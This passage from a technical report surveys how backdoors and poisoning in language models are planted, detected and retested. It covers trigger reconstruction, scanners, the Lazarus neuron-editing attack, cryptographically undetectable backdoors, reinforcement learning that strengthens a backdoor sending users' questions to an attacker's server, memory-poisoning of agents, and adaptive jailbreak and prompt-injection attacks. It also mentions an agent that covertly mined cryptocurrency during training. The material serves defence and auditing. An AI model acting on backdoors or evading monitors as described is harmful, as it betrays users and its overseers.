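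This tester had a lot of help, because the list always included the real trigger and the tester knew the planted behaviour and where in the prompt the trigger belonged. Even so, testing each model took about 3.6 million prompts. Trying every two-token string from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 1.5 trillion prompts.

False alarms are common because many strings make a weakly protected model misbehave. In one backdoored version of Llama 3.1 8B, the median random token led to harmful answers 53% of the time. In a safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens tested flipped the label, so the real trigger's top ranking was uninformative.

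To separate triggers from such strings, Hughes and colleagues look inside the model. Let *B* measure how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input *x*. They compute

$$\sigma_1(x)=\Bigl\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\Bigr\rVert_{\text{op}},$$

which is large when small changes to the input strongly affect how *B* depends on the parameters *θ*. A trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ should fall when the trigger is present. Keeping only the tokens that lowered σ₁ to at most 80% of its normal value removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. However, the study's description of the method gives a cut-off of 70%, so the 80% rule still needs a test on new models.

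Testers don't always need the exact trigger. When Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases referring to Joe Biden, the names of other US presidents activated it up to 97% of the time. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters. An attacker can prevent this by training the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training had the same effect by accident.

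### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester who has the model's parameters can use optimisation to search for the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to do this on five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Sheshadri and colleagues later tested latent adversarial training on the same models. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the preference data, so the backdoors were strong. For each model, entrants looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers to all prompts as harmful as possible, as measured by a reward model.

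The organisers added up the average rewards for the five models and got 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, the third reached −20.4, and the last did no better than using no trigger. One team found one trigger exactly and a second trigger except for its final exclamation mark.

The two best teams relied on having five models trained from the same base model, an advantage that a real tester rarely has. A token's embedding should differ most between two such models if the token belongs to one of their triggers. For each model, the winning team compared every token's embedding with its embedding in each of the other four, and kept the tokens that ranked among the 1,000 largest differences in all four comparisons. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 of the 32,001 tokens. Fifty candidate tokens can form about 310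 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the whole vocabulary. The method would not work if the attacker kept the embeddings fixed during poisoning, because there would be no differences to compare.

The contest also could not measure false alarms, because every model had a backdoor. False alarms are a real risk, since the winning team found a string for one model that worked better than the real trigger and shared no token with it. Hughes and colleagues had the same problem when their three gradient-based searches found general-purpose strings that got past the models' refusals but never recovered a planted trigger.

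If the trigger is a situation rather than a string, a tester can search for a change to the model's activations that causes the bad action, then work out what the change represents. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this knowing the bad action in advance. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Inverting a known output

Prompt inversion, usually an attack on confidentiality, can help a tester who has already seen the bad output. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, present a search method called SODA, which looks for the input that gives the same token probabilities as the recorded output *y*. It minimises

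$$\Phi(x')=\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x',y_{<i}),\;p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\bigr),$$

where *x* is the unknown input, *x*′ is a guess and *d* is a distance between probability distributions. Words can't change gradually, so SODA starts with an even mixture of all tokens at each position and adjusts the mixtures by gradient descent. After each step, it checks whether the most heavily weighted tokens reproduce the probabilities. If the search gets stuck, it restarts from random mixtures.

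SODA recovered six triggers exactly, each in under 1,000 steps, from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that the organisers of an earlier contest had poisoned. The triggers were strings from the training data, so prompt inversion also recovered training data. The study doesn't report how many triggers the search missed, so we can't calculate a detection rate.

SODA depends on access to the model's token probabilities. In a 33-million-parameter model, it recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens from the full probabilities for one output token, but only 3.6% from 25 tokens of output text. It also works best on short inputs. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it recovered 42.4% of five-token inputs and none of the ten-token inputs, so an attacker could defeat it with a longer trigger. A failed search doesn't show that the model has no backdoor, since the tester may have guessed the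 wrong length or stopped too early.

SODA is therefore useful when someone has saved a suspicious output and its probabilities but not the prompt, since a saved prompt would already contain the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use training-data extraction to find the trigger. They noticed that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner needs the model's files but does no further training, and its search doesn't use the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

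1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Many of them resemble fine-tuning examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a suspicion score.
4. It generates answers with the ten most suspicious fragments and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

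The score combines three effects of a trigger, weighted by *γ*, *δ* and *ζ*:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

Here *x* is the fragment and *P* is the set of prompts. *L*ₐₜₜₙ measures how much the model draws on the fragment while it processes the prompt. The model handles a trigger almost separately from the prompt, so this value is low for triggers. *L*ₑₙₜ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and *L*𝒹ᵢᵥ measures how likely its normal answer remains. A trigger lowers both, so the most suspicious fragments have the lowest scores.

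The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that printed a fixed insult, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The table compares the scanner's detection rates on the insult backdoor with those of two earlier scanners. BAIT, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the tester has to know the planted behaviour.

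| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT's percentages fit 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12, so the comparison may not be exact.

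The scanner caught 36 of the 41 backdoored models, but all 41 had the same trigger and the same planted output. The result shows that the scanner works across several base models and fine-tuning methods, but it is little evidence that the scanner would work on other triggers. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The search needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the last step needs some. To catch the coding backdoor, the team scored the answers with a program that looks for security flaws, so a tester would have to suspect insecure code.

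*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The check was weaker than the scanner's own first step because it used a single sampling setting and 30-token texts. Still, a topic can be worded in many ways, which leaves no repeated string to extract.

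Poison from pretraining may be just as hard to extract, since Bullwinkel and colleagues considered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. They also did not test adaptive attacks, but they note that an attacker could make the backdoor respond only to the full trigger, so that partial reconstructions would not activate it.

### Reading the weights and activations

Some methods look for traces of a backdoor in the parameters without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) calculates a statistic for every token in the vocabulary from a fine-tuned model's parameters. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with about 360 million parameters each, the token with the highest value was part of the trigger.

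The statistic is computed from the model's early layers, but it still worked in 12 of 14 cases in which the attacker left those layers unchanged. When an attacker who knew about the statistic added it to the training loss as a penalty, the method recovered neither of two triggers, and the backdoors still worked every time.

Activation monitors have a similar weakness. They usually check individual prompts during use rather than whole models, so they can detect a backdoor only when someone supplies the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of known sleeper agents ranked a random triggered case as more suspicious than a random normal one over 99% of the time. This figure does not give the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate.

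Other backdoors may lack the signal that such classifiers detect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a trigger that switches the output from English to another language. Simple classifiers still labelled the activations as English through the middle and later layers, although the trigger's signal was already present in those activations and affected the output.

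An attacker can also train a model to evade activation monitors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) still detected such a model's triggered prompts perfectly, because its method doesn't rely on activation patterns. However, the model had not been trained to evade this kind of detector.

For masked diffusion models, Wang and colleagues' token-hiding method detected 99.3% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, a rate that would still interrupt one in 20 ordinary requests. The best method they adapted from other models detected 54.8% of triggered prompts.

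### Lazarus and the problem of rare tampering

An attacker who can edit a model's parameters doesn't need poisoned data to plant a backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten neurons. It edits neurons in the last feed-forward block that normally do almost nothing, so that each one forces a single token of the attacker's command when the trigger is present. In an 8-billion-parameter agent, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that block produced the command in at least 98.8% of test runs with the trigger and in none of the runs without it.

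Filtering the training data can't stop this attack, because no poisoned examples exist. For the same reason, Microsoft's scanner would have no memorised examples to extract. The attacker does need write access to the parameters, but an employee could have that, as could anyone who uploads a modified copy of an open model.

The edit still leaves traces in the parameters. An AI agent built a detector that works without a clean version for comparison. It flagged 91.4% of edited test checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. This is useful for testing a single suspicious model. If the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model was tampered with, a flag raises that to about 90%.

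For routine scanning of a large collection, nearly all the flags would be wrong. Suppose 1 in 1,000 checkpoints is tampered with. The probability that a flagged one is tampered with is

$$\frac{0.001\times0.914}{0.001\times0.914+0.999\times0.097}\approx0.0093.$$

Out of 100,000 checkpoints, the detector would correctly flag 91 and wrongly flag about 9,690, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To confirm that a scanner's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, far more than the 13 in the Microsoft scanner's test.

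Passing the detector is more informative than failing it. A pass lowers the chance of tampering from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500, assuming the attacker can't run the detector before releasing the model. An attacker who can could make new versions until one passes. If each version had an independent 8.6% chance of passing, this would take about 12 attempts on average.

Comparing a checkpoint with the official model it supposedly comes from should be a better test for backdoors. Zeng, Severi and colleagues point out that their attack changes a few parameters a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning and compression change the parameters broadly. The comparison doesn't help if someone tampered with the official model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues also recommend limiting what agents can access and logging their commands, which reduces the damage from a backdoor that every test misses.

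### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, and the company can then sell applicants a tiny change to their applications that guarantees approval.

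One backdoor construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid one. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier, which treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's normal answer. A tester without the secret key can't find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof of this assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

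That construction hides the triggers, but a tester who reads the parameters might notice the signature check. A stronger construction also withstands a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer,

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where the vectors *gᵢ* are random and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. The attacker follows this procedure exactly but draws the *gᵢ* from a slightly different distribution, so that a secret vector *k* makes every product *gᵢ* · *k* almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input shifts each cosine by half a cycle, and since cos(*a* + π) = −cos *a*, every term changes sign and so does the answer.

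Telling these vectors from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. A similar construction for another simple network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard.

### What this means for poisoned text

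The theorem on reading the parameters doesn't cover current language models, because it applies to networks whose first layer stays random, and developers train every layer of a language model. Both constructions also require the attacker to control the training process or the finished model, and someone who only publishes poisoned web pages controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors from data poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them.

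In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a more specific limit on poisoning. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and can teach it to the model only through labelled examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many examples of triggers and non-triggers can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning.

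Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

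This offers a tester limited reassurance, because the defender needs many examples of the trigger, and finding even one is usually the hard part. A rare ten-token string is trivial to identify from a few examples but practically impossible to guess. Kaneko obtained examples by searching for strings that made a backdoored model produce its planted output. This worked for triggers made of a few strings but mostly failed when ten had to appear together. The search also relied on the planted output, which a tester may not know.

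The attacker also doesn't need a rule that works on new inputs, because one memorised trigger would be enough for an attack. With the rule that was too hard to learn, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly.

Attackers who edit parameters directly face no such limit. Kaneko describes work by Draguns and coauthors (2024), who built cryptographic functions into a transformer's parameters so that testers can't make the model reveal the backdoor. Christiano and coauthors (2025) proved that a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives if the attacker's functions are efficiently learnable. Under a stronger cryptographic assumption, they proved that this is impossible for a much broader class of functions.

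### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can try to disable a backdoor without first detecting it, but further training does not do this reliably. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but its gradient is zero for every loss. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged. A developer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but would not know why.

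They also analysed a defence that averages the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, the original and changed inputs get nearly the same answer and the backdoor fails. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and too much noise makes the classifier useless. The defence is also hard to apply to text, where an inserted trigger can be as long as the attacker likes. A 2025 paper by Goldwasser and coauthors, which Kaneko cites, develops the idea of removing backdoors without detecting them.

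A customer could instead demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, since the attacker with the secret vector *k* tampers only with those. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training. The proof would rule out edits like Lazarus but not poisoned documents, because a supplier can follow the agreed procedure on poisoned data.

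## Repeating the tests as the model changes

A test result applies to one version of a model under particular conditions. Developers often continue training after the first tests, and an agent that keeps notes on past tasks can change its behaviour even while its parameters stay the same. Two studies from late 2026 describe backdoors that were almost inactive in early tests and became active later.

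### Clean training that strengthens a backdoor

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on ordinary examples mixed with poisoned ones. In each poisoned example, the assistant sends the user's question to a server the attacker controls and uses the reply in its answer. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of their answers. At that rate, a tester who checked 100 answers would most likely see no contact with the server.

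The team then ran reinforcement learning on clean data with an unmodified reward. The server returned correct answers, so contacting it earned a higher reward than the model's own attempts. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward *rᵢ* with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

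Suppose the model answers a hard question four times and only the answer that used the server is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The answer that used the server gets a value of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6, so training makes contacting the server more likely. If all four answers to an easy question are right, they get the same reward and nothing changes.

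The table shows the share of answers in which the model contacted the server. The held-out questions came from two datasets that the team had not used for training.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Afterwards, on training questions | Afterwards, on held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0–0.2% | Nearly 100% | About 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0–0.2% | About 98% | About 13% |

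Three repeat runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 reached between 40% and 65% on training questions. The change can also be abrupt. Qwen3-8B never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps but did so in nearly every answer by step 300, so a developer who tested it at step 140 would not have seen the behavior.

Lai and colleagues attribute the change to the higher reward and point out that the reward gap opened around step 80, before the behaviour spread. That timing is hard to reconcile with their report that no answer used the server until after step 144. A separate run supports the explanation better, since accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% as the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%.

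A version with a trigger needed far fewer poisoned examples, 30 for Qwen3-8B and nine for Claude Haiku 4.5. The trigger was an instruction common in multiple-choice datasets. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B contacted the server in about 30% of held-out answers with the trigger and in none without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 73% of answers with the trigger and about 7% without it.

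The server can also change how the model behaves when it doesn't contact the server. In one experiment, the server added insecure code to its correct answers, the model copied the code, and training rewarded the whole answer. On 300 held-out coding prompts, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with insecure code rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers written without the server. The share stayed at 2% in a model trained without poison. Shutting down the server after training would therefore stop the leak of users' questions but not the insecure code. A similar attempt to make Claude Haiku 4.5 recommend a brand of 3D printer failed because the model refused to copy the advertisement.

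The experiments gave the attacker several advantages. The server had the correct answer to every training and test question, which a real attacker could have only if the developer used public datasets. The model also needed internet access during training, so blocking outside connections would stop this attack. The same 600 steps of reinforcement learning did not strengthen the weak backdoor in a Qwen3-8B checkpoint trained with less poison.

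For reinforcement learning to strengthen a backdoor in this way, the behavior the backdoor triggers must also be rewarded. The download command in Hu and colleagues' backdoor did not help the agent with its training tasks, which may be why reinforcement learning barely changed the backdoor.

Automatic review of the training transcripts did not help much. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, but none of the 13 had contacted the server. Claude Haiku, prompted to act as an auditor, flagged 22 answers and was right about one, a precision of 4.5%. Precision doesn't show how many of the requests the auditor missed. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer who looked specifically for unusual tool use would probably catch the attack. But their final prompt already told the auditor to flag requests to outside servers, so this is less certain than they suggest.

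A log of every outside address the model contacts would be a more direct check. Lai and colleagues mention an Alibaba agent that opened a hidden network connection and mined cryptocurrency during reinforcement learning. Training-time monitoring did not detect this, and the company learned of it from firewall alerts.

### Agents that change through their memory

*Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that becomes active without further training. It targets agents that save notes from earlier tasks and consult them later. The attacker is the model's provider, who fine-tunes the model to hide markers in otherwise normal answers. The agent copies these answers into its memory. When it retrieves enough of them, the markers together form the trigger, and the model switches to the behaviour the provider chose. The rate of harmful behaviour rose from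 below 5% with an empty memory to around 90% once the memory had built up, without any action by the provider after release.

A standard safety test would miss this because it starts every conversation with an empty memory. Filling the memory with text from another source would miss it too, because that text would not contain the markers. The tester has to let the model build up its own memory over many tasks and then repeat the safety tests. Since the markers appear in ordinary answers, a tester could in principle also look for them before release.

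Outsiders can also attack an agent's memory by getting it to save a false or malicious note. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) planted such notes through the ordinary interfaces of ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 24 of 25 attempts on each. In its tests of agents' actions, models retrieved the note 94% to 98% of the time when a later task was related to the attacker's goal, but only 13% to 18% of the time otherwise. When models retrieved the note for a related task, they acted on it 60% to 89% of the time. A tester who tried only unrelated tasks would therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

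The effect of an attack also depends on how much else is in memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that planted notes still worked but had weaker effects when the memory already held harmless conversations, because more entries competed for retrieval. These conversations protected some memory systems more than others, so a result for one may not hold for another. Wan and colleagues' backdoor could behave differently, since a longer history of the model's own answers contains more markers.

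### Measuring leakage with canaries

A developer can track memorisation from one version to the next by planting canaries, the random strings described earlier, in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure for this purpose. Suppose a canary is a sentence that ends in a random number. The tester has the model calculate the probability of the same sentence with every possible number and sorts the numbers from most to least likely. The rank of the canary is its position in that list. With *R* as the set of all possible numbers,

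$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank}).$$

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 29.9. If the canary ranks 250 millionth in the first version of a model, its exposure is 29.9 − 27.9 = 2. If it ranks 1,000th in the next version, its exposure is about 19.9, and an attacker who tries the numbers in the model's order needs 1,000 guesses, compared with an average of 500 million when guessing at random. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses, up to the maximum of 29.9 for a canary that ranks first.

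A canary that the model hasn't memorised can rank anywhere, and *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) gives its expected exposure as 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44. Such a canary has a 2⁻ᵗ chance of reaching an exposure of at least *t*, or about one in 1,000 for an exposure of 10. A developer who tests 1,000 unmemorised canaries can therefore expect about one to reach 10 by chance.

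Carlini and colleagues trained a small network with about 600,000 parameters on financial news that included one nine-digit canary, and the canary ranked first out of a billion possible values. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which used an older type of network trained on billions of word sequences. Even canaries inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, far too low to extract them. The model showed no sign of memorising rare canaries.

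Exposure doesn't measure how often the model outputs a secret. In the small network, the most likely first digit was 0, although the top-ranked canary began with 2. Ranking every candidate takes too long when there are many, so testers often rank the canary against a random sample. If the canary ranks above all 10,000 numbers in a sample, the tester knows only that the canary's exposure is probably around 13 or higher.

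A repeatable leakage test can combine exposure with extraction and membership inference:

1. Before training, the developer generates random canaries in the format of the real private data. Half go into the training data, some once and others many times, and the developer keeps the rest out.
2. After each training stage, the developer calculates the exposure of every canary.
3. The developer prompts the model with the text that precedes each canary, and with the openings of real training passages, and records how many it completes correctly. The prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts stay the same for every version.
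4. The developer sets a loss threshold that flags 1% of the canaries kept out of training, then counts how many of the inserted ones it flags.

With 1,000 canaries in each half, the threshold in the last step flags ten of those kept out. Flagging 12 of the inserted ones would be no clear sign of leakage, but flagging 80 would be strong evidence of it. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses the same comparison to check artificial text generated by a model fine-tuned on private records. It also found that the canaries a model memorises best become more random as fine-tuning trains more parameters. Using the same kind of canary for larger models could therefore understate the leakage.

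Small changes in extraction rates can be due to chance. If one version of a model completes 10 of 10,000 passages and the next completes 20, the difference of 10 has a standard error of √30 ≈ 5.5. Even this doubling is within two standard errors, so the developer would need to test more passages to confirm it.

Google's PaLM 2 report measured how well the model recovered inserted canaries, which shows what happens to a secret that appears a known number of times in the training data. Google's later reports on Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, and its 2025 report on VaultGemma, tested samples of real training passages to measure how much typical text leaks.

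### When canary results mislead

Two versions of a model can have very different exposure scores for reasons unrelated to how well they protect real records. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions. Each canary was a four-digit code that appeared eight times. The table shows the median exposure, which cannot exceed 13.29 for such a code.

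| Learning rate | Canaries in the first fifth of training | In the middle fifth | In the last fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling over time | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, the model memorized the most recent canaries best, but with a falling rate, the last canaries had little effect because the final updates were tiny. A developer who put all the canaries at the end and then switched to a falling rate would see the canaries' exposure drop from the maximum to almost chance level, even though real records from earlier in training could have become more exposed.

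Canaries also affect one another's exposure. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when other canaries in the same run appeared more often. A fair comparison between model versions therefore requires the same canaries, in the same positions and numbers, and a check that the training schedule hasn't changed.

Whether the customer's message included the code had the largest effect. The assistant's answer always included it in the training examples. When the message did too, the model learned to copy the code, and median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. When the message left the code out, the model had to memorise it, and median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. A developer who puts canaries in both the message and the answer could conclude that the model memorises nothing,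 although secrets that appear only in answers leak easily.

A test can also overstate memorisation if the prompt contains the code, because the model can simply copy it. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing each canary with the code visible, hidden and replaced by a different one, and reporting both exposure and exact recovery. Their experiments cover only fine-tuning.

### What a clean result proves

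Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If it fails each independent test with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001.$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate on this kind of input is below about 0.1%. When a large number of tests produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit, so 300 clean tests give a limit of about 1%. Even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 failures in a million requests.

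The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Sampling 100 prompts 30 times each also produces 3,000 answers, but failures often cluster on particular prompts, as they did with Hu and colleagues' agents. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and the limit is about 3%.

The result doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger was missing from the tests. Suppose a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts and always makes the model fail. An attacker who knows the trigger can cause a failure every time, but the overall failure rate on ordinary prompts is one in a million, well within the 0.1% limit. A test of 3,000 ordinary prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including the trigger.

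Each new version also needs its own tests, because 3,000 clean results on the old version can't be added to 3,000 on the new one. If a developer tests 20 versions and each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 limits of 0.1% at once, the developer would need about 6,000 clean tests per version.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

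Repeating a fixed list of attacks shows whether old problems have come back, but a real attacker can adapt the attack to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

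In each automated method, a program repeatedly proposes several attacks, scores how close each comes to working, and uses the best to propose better ones. Some methods used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the attacks, and others had a language model rewrite the most successful attempts. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them.

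These results concern attacks on a model in use, so they don't show how often defences against poisoning or extraction fail, but the same method can test those defences. A developer who relies on a backdoor scanner could tell a separate team how the scanner works, have the team plant backdoors in test copies of the model, and count how many the scanner misses. For extraction, a team that knows about the output filter could try to recover canaries in a slightly altered form.

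Nasr and colleagues stress that withstanding even a strong attack doesn't prove a defence secure, since a better attack may exist. Automated grading can also introduce errors, because a language model that judges whether an attack worked can be fooled. The team therefore checked its successful attacks by hand.

### When test failures become training data

Developers want to train a model on the failures they find, but the model may learn to handle those attacks and little else. Three of the 12 defences trained a model on known attacks. Against one of them, Meta SecAlign, a fixed set of prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time, and adaptive search raised this to 96%. The other two did no better. Nasr and colleagues draw the same conclusion from earlier work on images. Training gives meaningful protection only if it searches for new attacks as the model changes, as the method of Mądry and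 colleagues does, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

Training on test failures also makes the test less informative. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts, the developer trains it on those 50, and it then passes all 1,000. The formula for a clean result would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. That formula no longer applies, because the developer has changed the model to pass these prompts. The failure rate on new prompts of the same kind could still be several percent. Such training could also teach a backdoored model to recognise its trigger more precisely, as happened in *Sleeper Agents*.

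One solution is to keep some failures out of training, preferably every prompt from a particular attack method. Holding back a random tenth of the prompts is not enough if they closely resemble the rest. If the developer trains on failures from three methods and the success rate of a fourth also falls, the model has probably learned a defense that extends beyond those three. Once the developer starts making decisions based on results from the fourth method, it is no longer an independent test, so testers need a steady supply of new attacks.

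Leakage tests have the same weakness. A filter that blocks the canaries' format, or training that makes the model unlearn the canaries, reduces their extraction rate to zero without protecting real records. When a test reveals a real secret, the developer should replace it with an invented one before training on the transcript, because otherwise the training data will contain another copy of the secret.

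### Laws and guidance

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring repeated tests. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects "throughout their lifecycle". Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and attacks on confidentiality.

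Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and doesn't specify how often providers must test. It requires them to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but not how well it resisted attacks. It also has a rule for systems that continue to learn after release, whose biased outputs could affect their later inputs. Wan and colleagues' agents have a similar feedback loop, but the article leaves unclear whether an agent "learns" if its memory grows while its parameters stay fixed.

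These duties do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, adopted in summer 2026, postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

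Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay also gives European standards bodies time to work out how providers can comply. Once a standard is published in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards could therefore settle much of what Article 15 leaves open, such as which attacks to test for and when to repeat the tests.

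Other guidance is voluntary. The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks and defences but doesn't set a pass mark. OWASP, a nonprofit that lists common software security risks, has separate lists for language models and agents. The list for agents includes memory poisoning as a separate risk, according to the news site Forkast. US and allied security agencies also issued guidance on AI data security in 2025. A developer not covered by a binding law can use these documents to decide what to test, but has to set its own limits for attack success and leakage.
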